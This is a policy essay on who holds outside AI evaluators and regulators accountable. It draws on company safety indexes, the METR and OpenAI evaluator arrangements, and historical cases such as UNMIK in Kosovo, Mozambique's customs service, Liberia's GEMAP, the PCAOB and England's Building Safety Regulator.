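| Future of Life Institute | Nine companies' safety practices | June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | D− (median) | Mistral, F |

The three measures differ too much to show a trend, but the index is comparable with its previous edition, from winter 2025. Since then, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for some of the change. Two years after the Seoul summit, Z.ai and Mistral had signed the commitments but still had not published a framework.

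More seriously, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but the companies' policy changes are documented.

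The same index found that five developers, including those four, had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. So companies wrote more when a law required a document, but promised less about pausing, which no law required. Competition also explains why they promised less, but that is another reason a promise to pause needs a law that binds competitors too.

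A law can also be less effective if it relies on companies' own promises. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A developer can reduce its risk of being fined by keeping its framework vague. The EU's code of practice avoids some of this problem by specifying what a framework must contain.

### Have AI companies' promises delayed a law?

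Hadfield and Freedman warn that industry self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules while looking like accountability. The American record since 2023 is weak evidence for this. The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, and more than three years later Congress has not passed any. But Congress also fails to pass many laws that no industry has tried to prevent with promises.

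In Europe and California, companies' promises seem to have helped legislators. Both the EU's code and SB 53 built on frameworks that companies had already begun to write. If one company has published its danger limits, its competitors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring the same is impractical. This may be the best argument for voluntary schemes, though it applies only to places that were prepared to legislate.

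The White House accord of September 2026 clearly did not end the demand for a law. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released their outline and draft after the accord, and Anthropic, which had signed the accord, was circulating its own draft bill within weeks. If the accord had reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate, interest in new bills should have fallen.

This test is not very demanding, though, because members of Congress can propose a bill without persuading anyone else. The sponsors already wanted a law, while a voluntary scheme reduces support among people who are undecided. Even in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027 with a Democratic majority in the Senate, a law will need some Republican senators to end a filibuster, and either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump signed the accord. The accord also covers most of the leading American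 developers while requiring fairly little of them, the combination that reduced support with the least burden on companies in Malhotra and colleagues' simulations. A senator who would rather not vote for a regulator can now cite the accord as a reason. Nobody will know how much this matters until one of the stricter bills comes to a vote.

Public opinion is less of an obstacle. Hadfield and Freedman cite a Quinnipiac poll of more than 1,500 American adults in which nearly 70 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Years of company promises have evidently not satisfied these respondents, although the figure might have been higher without them.

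Public support for government regulation of AI varies by country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical sets of rules for AI in the workplace, policing and war. On average, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology companies by only about 3 percentage points, whereas they preferred safety to innovation by 12. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred the government, Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the results in Brazil and South Africa to earlier research suggesting that people are more open to private authority where the state is less able to handle complex technology. If they are right, a weak state has trouble threatening companies with regulation partly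 because its own citizens don't expect it to regulate AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a law. Some of their leaders probably do want to be regulated, but asking for a law can also help a company avoid strict regulation, because a modest law can forestall a stricter one. A law does this more reliably than a promise because competitors have to obey it too. If Congress had passed Anthropic's October draft, with its high bar for suspending a model, supporters of the SAFE AI Act would have found it harder to argue that the country still needed their bill.

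## To whom do outside bodies answer?

A law that creates or licenses an outside body can also name someone to supervise it. Without such a law, the body usually answers to its funders, members or clients, who are seldom the people its mistakes would hurt most.

### Those who grant power and those affected by it

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) distinguish two groups who might judge a powerful body: those who gave it power and those its decisions affect. In a democracy these are mostly the same people, because voters choose the government and live under its laws.

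The World Bank answers to governments rather than to the people its projects affect. Governments created the Bank and fund it, and the richest of them control its board through weighted votes. Senior officials who badly antagonize the US government have to resign, as the economist Joseph Stiglitz did. A farmer who loses land to a dam that the Bank financed has no such power over it. The Bank's officials can therefore sincerely call it accountable, and its critics can just as sincerely disagree.

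An international AI agency would answer to its member states. A treaty would define its job, and the states could cut its budget or replace its head. Companies and nonprofits often have power that nobody delegated to them, so nobody can take it back. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have such undelegated power if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic launched it without government oversight, as they plan.

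Giving everyone affected a say is attractive in principle but hard to arrange. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys gasoline could take part in OPEC's meetings. Frontier AI is an even harder case, because a weapon built with a model's help could kill people who had never heard of the model, and no election could include everyone at risk.

Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms that already restrain powerful bodies in world politics. Superiors can dismiss subordinates, states can supervise the organizations they created, funders can withhold money, and courts can enforce rules. Markets, peer organizations and the public can punish bad behavior. Funders and reputation are the main restraints on a private evaluator of AI models. The evaluator also depends on developers for access, which encourages leniency, because a developer may shut out an evaluator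 for being too harsh but has little reason to shut one out for being too lenient.

All seven mechanisms work after the fact, although the prospect of punishment can deter people beforehand. Grant and Keohane contrast them with checks and balances, such as a veto, which require someone else's agreement before a decision takes effect. Holding an evaluator accountable for clearing a dangerous model would not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded, so the most dangerous decisions need a veto as well.

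### Why expert agents are hard to control

A government that formally delegates a task may still struggle to stay in charge of it. *The Governor's Dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to a trade-off between the outside body's competence and the government's control. A government delegates to an outside body because the body can do something the government can't, which also makes it hard for the government to tell whether the work was done well or to find a replacement if it wasn't. The government can tighten control with detailed instructions and frequent reports, but a body that needs permission for every step will be slower and less able to use the judgment it was chosen for.

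If a ministry licenses one excellent AI evaluator and two mediocre ones, its threat to revoke the excellent evaluator's license is weak, because everyone knows that doing so would leave only the mediocre ones to evaluate frontier models. If the ministry instead prescribes every test, the evaluator may comply but run outdated tests.

The ministry has even less control over a body whose authority it did not grant. METR's influence comes from its reputation among researchers, so a government that wants its help can offer money or legal powers but has no license to revoke. A few government experts who could spot-check the outside body's work would ease part of the dilemma.

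### UN rule in Kosovo

The UN governed a whole territory in Kosovo, so its record there is an extreme test of what happens when an outside body answers to those who appointed it but not to the people it governs. In June 1999, after NATO's air war, Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces and officials, and the Security Council put the UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) in their place. The head of the mission, a special representative of the UN secretary-general, had all legislative and executive power, including control of the courts. The Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016), which later heard complaints against UNMIK, describes the mission as a "surrogate state" without a state's usual separation of powers.

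UNMIK was accountable to those who had given it power, since the secretary-general could replace its head and the Security Council could change its mandate. Residents of Kosovo could do neither, and they could not sue the mission, because UNMIK's *Regulation No. 2000/47* (2000) made it immune from any legal process and made its staff immune for everything they did in their official capacity. The special representative signed this regulation in August 2000 and backdated it to the start of the mission. The secretary-general could waive a staff member's immunity, but only if that did not harm UNMIK's interests.

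International organizations usually have immunity so that a host government can't use its courts to interfere with them. Kosovo's ombudsperson objected that this reason made no sense where the organization was the government. UNMIK had created the ombudsperson's office, and its *Regulation No. 2000/38* (2000) let the ombudsperson investigate complaints and make recommendations but not order anyone to act. The ombudsperson reported rights violations by UNMIK to the special representative, who was in charge of the people responsible. UNMIK often refused to cooperate. In 2006 it removed the ombudsperson's power to investigate international institutions, and Human Rights Watch and other nonprofits strongly criticized the change.

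By then European governments and human rights groups were pressing for something better. The options included extending the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights to Kosovo and setting up a special human rights court, as Bosnia had done. UNMIK's lawyers and UN headquarters chose the weakest option, an advisory panel. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had recommended that UNMIK promise to accept the panel's findings except in extraordinary circumstances and to compensate victims where appropriate. But the final regulation left the special representative free to ignore the findings. The panel first met in November 2007, more than eight years after UNMIK took power.

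### The lead-poisoning case

One of the panel's best-known cases concerned displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families who lived in camps on lead-contaminated soil in northern Mitrovica between 1999 and 2010. In 2008, residents complained to the panel that UNMIK had left them there while they and their children fell ill. The case eventually covered 138 people.

UNMIK changed the panel's rules while the case was pending. The panel had planned a public hearing in 2009 on a different case, about deaths at a protest, but the special representative opposed it and it never took place. UNMIK then issued a direction that let it challenge the panel's right to hear a case at any stage, even after the panel had accepted the case. The direction also barred complaints submitted after March 31, 2010.

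In 2010 the panel set the lead-poisoning case aside so that the families could first try the UN's internal claims process. UN lawyers rejected their claims the next year, saying they amounted to a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate. The panel then reopened the case. In 2016 it found that UNMIK had violated the families' rights and that racial prejudice had affected its response. Officials had, for instance, blamed the health crisis on the residents' "unhealthy" way of life. They had also failed to provide regular screening and adequate care for pregnant women.

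That April the special representative, Zahir Tanin, expressed regret and referred the claim for compensation to UN headquarters. In a note to its press release, UNMIK (2016) described the panel as "not a tribunal but an advisory body". In 2017 the UN announced a voluntary trust fund for projects to help the affected communities, but the fund did not entitle any of the complainants to compensation.

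The case was fairly typical. The panel found violations in 83 of the last 88 cases it considered, according to IntelliNews' *Human rights panel slams violations by UN mission in Kosovo*. Prishtina Insight quotes its final annual report, which concluded that the process had "obtained no redress for the complainants" and that they had been "victimized twice". The panel's members were not neutral about how UNMIK had treated them, but UNMIK's press release supports their main complaint that the panel's findings were not binding.

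Rost uses three tests of accountability: whether anyone can find out what a body has done, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. The panel could find out what UNMIK had done and, to some extent, make it justify itself, but nobody in Kosovo could impose consequences.

An AI agency could have the same immunity as UNMIK, though few of UNMIK's particular abuses could recur, because no one proposes to give such an agency a police force or a territory. States usually grant international organizations immunity when they set them up, and people harmed by a model that an AI agency had wrongly cleared might find that no court would hear their claim against the agency. States would have to settle this in the founding treaty. In Kosovo, the review came years late, and UNMIK controlled its scope, its deadline and what happened to its findings.

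### The dispute over Bosnia

Some people think unaccountable power is temporarily worth having where local institutions don't work, and they had a better case in Bosnia. The 1995 peace agreement created an international High Representative to oversee its civilian provisions. In Bonn in 1997, the governments supervising the peace decided that the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss elected officials.

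Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin attacked these "Bonn powers" in *Travails of the European Raj* (2003), comparing the High Representative to the British officials who once ruled India. They argued that an emergency power had become a routine way of governing, with no effective means of appeal. The power also spared Bosnian politicians from compromising or defending unpopular decisions, which they could leave to a foreigner. In June 2004 the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials on a single day.

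Defenders, including Ashdown, replied that nationalist parties were using Bosnia's complicated constitution to block even basic laws. The High Representative had imposed a common license plate design, for example, so that drivers could cross the former front lines without revealing which side they came from. Imposed property laws helped people reclaim homes they had lost in the war, and by the end of 2004 the authorities had settled most of about 200,000 claims. Defenders could also point out that the High Representative answered to the dozens of governments and international organizations that had granted the power, but Knaus and Martin had never said that this kind of accountability was lacking.

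The license plates are a good argument for letting an outsider impose a law when a parliament is deadlocked, but not for dismissing people without a hearing. Bosnia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2000 that it could review laws the High Representative imposed, and international supervision continued after that ruling. When the court ruled in 2006 that dismissed officials must have a remedy, the High Representative issued an order that prevented Bosnia from providing one.

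An outside body with emergency powers over AI might also face a deadlocked government, for example one that cannot agree whether to suspend a dangerous model. The Bosnian experience supports letting the body act first, provided the developer and the people who depend on the model can appeal soon afterwards to someone the body does not control.

### Do outside services weaken trust in the government?

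Knaus and Martin worried about politicians' habits, but outside bodies might also make citizens lose confidence in their own government when they see foreigners doing its work. People who don't trust their government are probably less willing to pay taxes or obey its rules, which would make it harder for that government ever to regulate anything itself.

Experiments on foreign aid give little support to this fear. Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters tested it in Bangladesh for *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (2018). In a national survey, they gave some respondents information about an American-funded health project and told a randomly chosen group explicitly who paid for it. This information raised people's confidence in local authorities. It also slightly improved their opinion of the United States, though not their views on its foreign policy.

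*How Do Different Forms of Foreign Aid Affect Government Legitimacy?* (2020), by Kate Baldwin and Winters, describes a similar experiment in Uganda that distinguished between kinds of aid, including aid that bypasses the government. Overall, it found little sign that learning about foreign aid made people see their government as less legitimate. Robert Blair and Winters reviewed the wider research the same year in *Foreign Aid and State-Society Relations*. The results were mixed, but studies found no effect or a positive one more often than they found the damage critics had expected.

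One likely explanation is that citizens give their government credit for attracting the help. This improves trust but may not improve accountability, because voters may reward officials for work that somebody else did. The experiments mostly measured opinions soon after people received a little information, so they provide little evidence about the effects of decades of outside provision.

The effect is probably weaker for AI testing, since people visit a clinic but never see a model evaluation. A more plausible danger is that when a government announces that foreign experts have tested a model, its citizens will assume their own officials could act if the test found a problem.

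### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would take the same first step (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Anthropic described its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

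| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Six METR staff have access similar to an employee's | Each organization works within an agreed scope |
| What the company may remove from a report | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

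METR seems to have more freedom at Anthropic, whose other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has the advantage of using several organizations, which may notice each other's omissions. A request to delay publication is weaker than a veto, but an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may find the request hard to refuse. Even a short delay could matter if OpenAI were about to release the model.

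Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Bank examiners come from a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does. The bank can't refuse to admit them or choose a different agency because it dislikes their findings.

Payment is harder to compare. Before these agreements, METR's policy was to take no fees from developers for its evaluations, although it accepted free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a for-profit company, and Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, has owned part of it since investing in 2025. That stake hardly makes Goodfire independent, although it might make the company less lenient toward OpenAI.

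METR also advises the EU's AI Office, so METR's staff might learn of a problem at Anthropic or OpenAI that the office would want to know about, while owing the company confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators usually get inside access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They recommend standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient evaluator, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They would also give unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A rule of that kind would resolve METR's conflict, because everyone would know in advance what the AI Office was entitled to see.

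None of this gives the evaluators power over a release. At most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but "cannot stop anything". They want someone outside the company to have the authority to stop a system, and proof that the authority works, because a power nobody has used or tested may not exist in practice. As a first step, they ask only that companies publish who can say no to a decision and how often challenges have changed decisions. They accept that publication makes a company answer questions but does not ensure that a bad answer has consequences.

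Publishing a critical report can still put pressure on a company. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and such a report from METR could frighten investors. But investors care mainly about harm that costs the company money, and may not mind risks to other people.

It is also unclear who would hold METR responsible if it missed a danger. Its board could dismiss people and its donors could stop giving, but users of Claude could do little except complain. Punishing evaluators for every danger they missed, however, might lead them to avoid the hardest tests or call every model dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the similar example of surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. It would be fairer to judge evaluators on whether they disclosed their evidence and uncertainty and answered warnings from their own staff.

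### Limits on private regulators in the US Constitution

Congress could give a private body the power these evaluators lack, but only if a government agency stays in charge. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set binding wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum coal prices and a government commission approved them.

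Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, has used this principle against FINRA, the brokers' regulator. FINRA had ordered Alpine to stop certain practices, and in 2023 it began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm for allegedly disobeying the order. Alpine asked a federal court to halt the proceeding, arguing that FINRA was exercising government power under too little government control.

In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., partly agreed with Alpine. It ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking a review had passed, because an earlier expulsion might put the firm out of business before the SEC could act. The court let the proceeding continue, although one judge would have stopped that too. The ruling was a preliminary one about which side was likely to win, and it did not declare FINRA unconstitutional.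 In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the ruling in place and the remaining claims to the lower courts.

That same month, the Supreme Court found no constitutional problem with a private company helping to run a federal telephone subsidy, because the company advised the Federal Communications Commission and the commission made the final decisions. The justices also told lower courts to reconsider several cases about a private authority that Congress had created to regulate horse racing. Appeals courts had disagreed about whether the authority could enforce its rules with so little government involvement.

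These cases suggest that a private AI body could safely write tests and report the results to an agency. The later stage of Hassabis's plan would be riskier, because a model that failed the body's assessment could not go on sale in the United States. If Congress let the body impose such bans with immediate effect, a start-up with a single model could argue much as Alpine did. Congress could instead require an agency to confirm each ban before it took effect, or let the agency issue emergency bans at the body's request. Either option would be slower than a private ban, and would be a real check only if the agency had its own experts.

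These limits apply only to government power. A member expelled from the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not have the same constitutional argument, because a developer can stay in business without belonging to it. The awkward result of the constitutional rule is that a private body with real power must answer to a federal agency, while one that developers can ignore may answer only to its founders.

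### What can a citizen without a regulator do?

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to hack a hospital's computers in Nairobi, and a patient dies because doctors can't open the medical records. An evaluator in California had tested the model and missed the weakness. The patient's family wants compensation and wants the developer to fix the model.

Kenya has no AI regulator, but the family could try to sue the developer in Kenya, because in April 2025 the country's High Court ruled that it could hear a lawsuit against Meta over Facebook posts that the plaintiffs blame for killings in Ethiopia. The family would have to show which model the criminals had used and what the developer had done wrong, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's computers. If they won and the developer had no property in Kenya, they would probably need a foreign court's help to collect the money.

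They could also sue in the United States, but American judges can send a case abroad if they think a foreign court is better placed to hear it. A judge in New York did this in 1986 with the case brought by victims of the Bhopal gas leak. Three years later, Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, though India had sought roughly $3 billion.

Suing the evaluator would be harder still, since it had no contract with the hospital or the family and might argue that it owed them nothing. The EU's AI Office offers no general complaints procedure, even to Europeans who think a model is dangerous. If an international agency had tested the model, it would probably have immunity. The family could ask Kenya's government to protest, and Grant and Keohane regard pressure through national governments as a form of participation. But they warn that relying on it could widen the gap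 between rich and poor countries, because rich countries tend to be more democratic. Rich countries can also make stronger threats against a developer.

The family's prospects depend more on liability law than on who tests the models. Kenya could require any company that sells access to a frontier model there to accept the jurisdiction of Kenyan courts, keep a local representative, and hold insurance or other assets that a court could reach. A government can write and enforce such a law without employing anyone who can test a frontier model. A group of African countries would have a better chance than Kenya alone of making developers agree.

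## What happened when outside bodies handed functions over

Sponsors often call an outside body temporary, but critics often doubt that it will ever leave. Outsiders have inspected factories in Bangladesh, run the customs service in Mozambique and co-signed government spending in Liberia, each time promising that local institutions would take over. Some of these functions passed to the state, usually later than planned, and one went to a body that the regulated industry helps run.

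### Factory inspections in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed near Dhaka and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, Western clothing companies and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The Accord hired engineers to inspect the factories that supplied its members, published their findings and set deadlines for repairs. It couldn't close a factory, but its members had signed a binding contract to stop buying from any that refused to make repairs.

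The engineers inspected more than 1,600 factories. By 2020, according to the Accord's own figures, the factories had fixed over 90 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections, although some expensive work, such as installing fire alarms, was unfinished. Factories that supplied other buyers came under a government program, which made much slower progress.

The Accord was due to end in 2018, but its members agreed to stay for up to three more years. They would leave earlier if the government showed it could inspect factories, get hazards fixed, enforce the law, publish the results and resolve workers' complaints. These conditions were sensible, but no neutral party was responsible for deciding whether the government had met them. Officials and factory owners said that Bangladesh was ready. Campaign groups replied that serious hazards remained in hundreds of factories under the government's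 program. Each side had a reason to take the position it did, because the owners had to pay for the repairs the Accord ordered and the unions would lose influence if it left.

Bangladesh's High Court had ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office, and at the government's request it moved the deadline to November 30, 2018. The court also declared that the government's inspection agency, the Remediation Coordination Cell, would need to be ready by then, according to Fair Wear's *Update on RMG Sustainability Council RSC in Bangladesh* (2020). The Accord appealed, and the Supreme Court repeatedly postponed its decision.

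In May 2019 the Accord made a deal with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), which represents factory owners. The government endorsed the deal. Under its terms, the Accord could stay for another 281 working days, after which a new RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council would take over its staff and equipment, according to Albright Stonebridge Group's *ASG Analysis*. The two sides signed the final agreement on January 14, 2020, according to Accord and BGMEA's *Joint Statement Accord* (2020), and the council started work on June 1.

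Factory owners, clothing brands and trade unions have equal numbers of seats on the council's board, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2020). The function therefore passed to a Bangladeshi body but not to the state. The government's agency, which the court had told to get ready, coordinates with the council instead of replacing it. Factory owners, who had no vote in the Accord, gained a third of the seats.

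Inspections continued without a break because the council inherited all the Accord's local operations and staff, as International Accord's *RSC* (2022) confirms. Its independence is more doubtful. The Clean Clothes Campaign and other groups that had witnessed the original agreement objected that some of the factory owners had incited the government's campaign against the Accord. The brands signed a new binding agreement in 2021, so they can still threaten to stop buying. That threat remains the council's strongest sanction, so the council still depends on foreign customers.

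### Customs in Mozambique

Mozambique went further and let a foreign organization run a government department. After a long civil war, smuggling rings had strong control over the customs service. The government first hired a private company to inspect imports before they were shipped, but customs revenue still collapsed in 1995. Moïsé (2003), in *Trade Facilitation Reforms in the Service of Development*, points out that nobody was strengthening the customs service while the company carried out inspections.

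Crown Agents, a British organization, then won a contract to manage Mozambique's whole customs service from 1997 to 1999. According to Freight News' *British group take over Moz customs*, Crown Agents planned to bring in about 70 foreign officials to appoint key staff, train others, prevent fraud and buy computers. Mozambican managers would take over at the end of the three years.

The new managers weren't ready in time. The World Bank's *Customs Modernization Handbook* attributes this partly to optimistic assumptions about revenue and how many staff Crown Agents would have to replace. The government extended the contract by six months, then by three years, and then to the middle of 2005, so a job planned for three years took eight. During the extensions, Crown Agents moved from running the service to supervising and mentoring local managers. It was due to cut its consultants from 47 in mid-2000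 to 11 in mid-2003, but the government granted the last extension because the handover to senior managers needed more time.

Crown Agents kept direct control of intelligence, audit, staff misconduct and anticorruption work during this period, which was understandable because corruption was a main reason for hiring foreigners. But as a result, local managers got the least practice at the task they would find hardest.

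Buyonge's *Organisational Design of Customs in Sub-Saharan Africa* cites an assessment that revenue rose by 350 percent even though tariffs fell. Some of that increase probably came from trade recovering after Mozambique's war. An official interviewed in IMF Survey's *Reaping the full benefits of tax reform in Mozambique* called the customs reform a success and a possible model for other countries, but the IMF, which published the interview, had helped oversee the reform.

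Bribery remained common. In a 2005 survey, 29 percent of people named customs officials as recipients of bribes, more than any other group, according to an assessment for the American aid agency USAID by Spector, Schloss and colleagues. In *Corruption, Trade Costs, and Gains from Tariff Liberalization*, Sequeira (2016) tracked a random sample of shipments into Mozambique and found that about 80 percent involved a bribe before a tariff cut in 2008. Sequeira's research on ports, described by the LSE, found a lower probability of bribery in Maputo, at 53 percent, compared with 36 percent in Durban, South Africa.

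No comparable figures exist from before Crown Agents arrived, so bribery may have been worse in 1996. Sequeira also found that removing tariffs on some goods made bribes on them 30 percent less likely, because importers had less to gain from cheating. A government may therefore find a function easier to take over if it simplifies the rules first.

### Hired customs inspectors

More than 50 developing countries have tried the milder arrangement that failed in Mozambique in 1995, in which a private company assists the customs service instead of replacing it. The company inspects shipments in the exporting country and tells the importing government what the goods are and how much they are worth. Local customs officers still collect the duty, but their superiors can compare what they collected with the company's report.

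*Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) compared tax records from 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000, including 19 with data from before and after they hired inspectors. Revenue from import duties rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years after the inspectors were hired. Other tax revenue hardly changed, so general economic growth or a better finance ministry probably doesn't explain the increase. The result held when Yang allowed for changes of national leader, finance minister and head of customs.

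The inspections more than paid for themselves. On Yang's cautious estimate, a country that collected $15.25 in duties on every $100 of imports would collect another $2.29 with inspections and pay the inspectors 90 cents in fees.

Hired inspection failed in some places, which the average does not show. *Committing to civil service reform* argues that it works best where the customs service already performs fairly well, and that elsewhere it can cost more than it is worth. In the Philippines, inspectors at first covered less than half of imports, and importers switched to categories that nobody inspected. Buyonge adds that hired inspection considerably weakened African customs services' own ability to value and classify goods, and that some importers began colluding with the inspectors as well as with customs officers.

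This loss of skill could make a handover harder, and the financial gain gives a government little reason to attempt one. A finance ministry that earns more from inspections than it pays for them would have to spend money on training now for a benefit that might arrive after the minister had left. Seven of the 19 countries in Yang's list had hired inspectors by the end of 1990, and four of those seven still had inspectors ten years later. Some governments do take the work back. Moïsé cites Angola as an example of how customs officers can resume valuing goods once they have proper rules and training.

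### Co-signing Liberia's spending

After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, donors suspected officials in the transitional government of stealing much of its revenue. In 2005 the government accepted the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program (GEMAP). Foreign financial controllers worked alongside Liberians in important agencies, and major transactions needed signatures from both. According to UNMIL, the UN mission in the country, the controllers also had to train local staff.

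A co-signer can block a payment before the money is gone, which is more useful than an audit a year later. Liberia's mining ministry had no co-signer, although officials expected mining to become the country's largest source of revenue. According to a program report archived by AidData, the government and donors considered adding one but decided against it because the adviser there was to have a different role.

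The donors linked the program's end to debt relief, which gave the government a strong reason to cooperate. In June 2010 Liberia qualified to have most of its foreign debt canceled, and IBI, one of the contractors, finished its work that September. The handover was simple because Liberian officials had been running the agencies throughout, and afterward they no longer needed a foreigner's signature.

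By then the government was presenting its budget on time and in line with the law, according to the report in AidData's archive. The International Development Group, which evaluated the American-led parts of the program, concluded that the program had made corruption harder but had not eliminated it. At a 2008 event, Liberia's finance minister, Antoinette Sayeh, described GEMAP as only one part of wider reforms and stressed President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf's leadership, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP 2008). Sayeh had a reason to credit the government, but her point is fair because a reforming president and the foreign controllers arrived at about the same time.

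The controls did not always hold after the foreign co-signers left. Liberia's central bank had been one of the agencies with a foreign co-signer under GEMAP. In 2019 an American-funded investigation found that the bank had ordered billions of Liberian dollars in new banknotes without the legislature's proper approval.

### Medicines and the World Health Organization

The WHO's prequalification program has no planned end. Since 2001 it has assessed medicines for diseases such as HIV, malaria and tuberculosis, and UN agencies use its list when deciding what to buy. A national regulator can rely on the WHO's assessment instead of repeating it, but still decides whether to allow the medicine in its country.

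The WHO also measures how close each regulator is to managing without this help. Its benchmarking tool has more than 260 indicators, covering tasks such as licensing products, testing them and detecting harm after they go on sale, according to World Pharma Today's *Singapore drug guard gets world's first WHO maturity level*. The result is one of four levels:

| Level | What the regulator has | Countries, October 2018 | Countries, April 2022 |
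|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system | 100 | 98 |
| 2 | A system that is still developing | 44 | 40 |
| 3 and 4 | A stable, well-functioning system; at level 4, an advanced one that keeps improving | 50 | 56 |

At that rate, the other 138 countries would need about 80 years to reach level 3. The pandemic covered half of that period, so the pace may have been unusually slow. Senegal and Rwanda have since become the seventh and eighth African countries to reach level 3, according to GMP Publishing's *WHO*. The most recent register of regulators at the top two levels is WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs) operating at maturity level 3 (ML3)* (August 2026).

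A regulator at level 3 can apply for a further evaluation of how it performs in practice. If it passes, it becomes a WHO-listed authority, whose decisions other countries can rely on. Thirty-nine agencies had this status by August 2025 (WHO, 2025). Regulators on a transitional list have until March 31, 2027 to complete the evaluation (Devex, *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*).

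The WHO's scale for rating national regulators gives governments a reason to strengthen them. The WHO won't prequalify a vaccine from a country whose regulator is at level 1 or 2, so a manufacturer there that wants to sell to UN agencies needs the regulator to improve. In Bangladesh, by contrast, factory owners gained from saying that the government was ready to take over, whether or not it was.

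A benchmark can miss that a regulator with good procedures lacks the independence to refuse a powerful company's product, which is one reason to evaluate the regulator's actual decisions. A country can reach level 3 without doing everything itself, and even capable regulators use each other's assessments to save time.

### Audit oversight in the United States

Until 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves. Large audit firms reviewed each other's work every three years under a program run by their professional association, and no large firm ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review about a month after the bankruptcy of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited.

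Nobody had planned to end the audit profession's self-regulation, but the Enron and WorldCom scandals discredited it. In July 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Google cites as one precedent for an AI standards body. The board can inspect and punish audit firms, and no more than two of its five members may be accountants by profession. Listed companies pay fees to fund it, so it does not depend on auditors or an annual appropriation from Congress for money.

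The law gave the SEC 270 days to determine that the board was ready, and the SEC did so in April 2003, just before the deadline. The board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as interim rules, which let inspections begin quickly, but some of those rules were still in force two decades later. A regulator that borrows an industry's standards to get started may keep them much longer than it intended.

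The board's inspections appear to have improved audits. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to admit its inspectors. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weaknesses in their clients' controls and to warn that a client might fail. Countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways, but the study is better evidence than a comparison of American audits before and after 2002.

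The public board was also open to capture. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from former board staff it had hired and from one person still working at the board. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

### High-rise approvals in England

Since the 1980s, developers in England have been able to choose whether the local council or a private inspector checks that a building meets the regulations. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. The council, rather than a private inspector, had approved the tower's refurbishment, but a government review after the fire still criticized the system for letting developers pick their own regulator.

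Parliament ended that choice for tall residential buildings. In October 2023 the new Building Safety Regulator took over approvals for those at least seven stories or 18 meters tall. Developers now need its permission before they start building, and it is supposed to decide on a new building within 12 weeks.

By 2025 many developers were waiting most of a year for approval. The regulator had the legal power and a start date but too few experts, so it had to assemble a team for each application from council inspectors, fire services and private specialists, who were scarce and had other work. The regulator also blamed poor applications, and many developers did fail to show that their designs met the regulations. Some of the delay may have prevented unsafe buildings, but it also held up repairs to existing ones.

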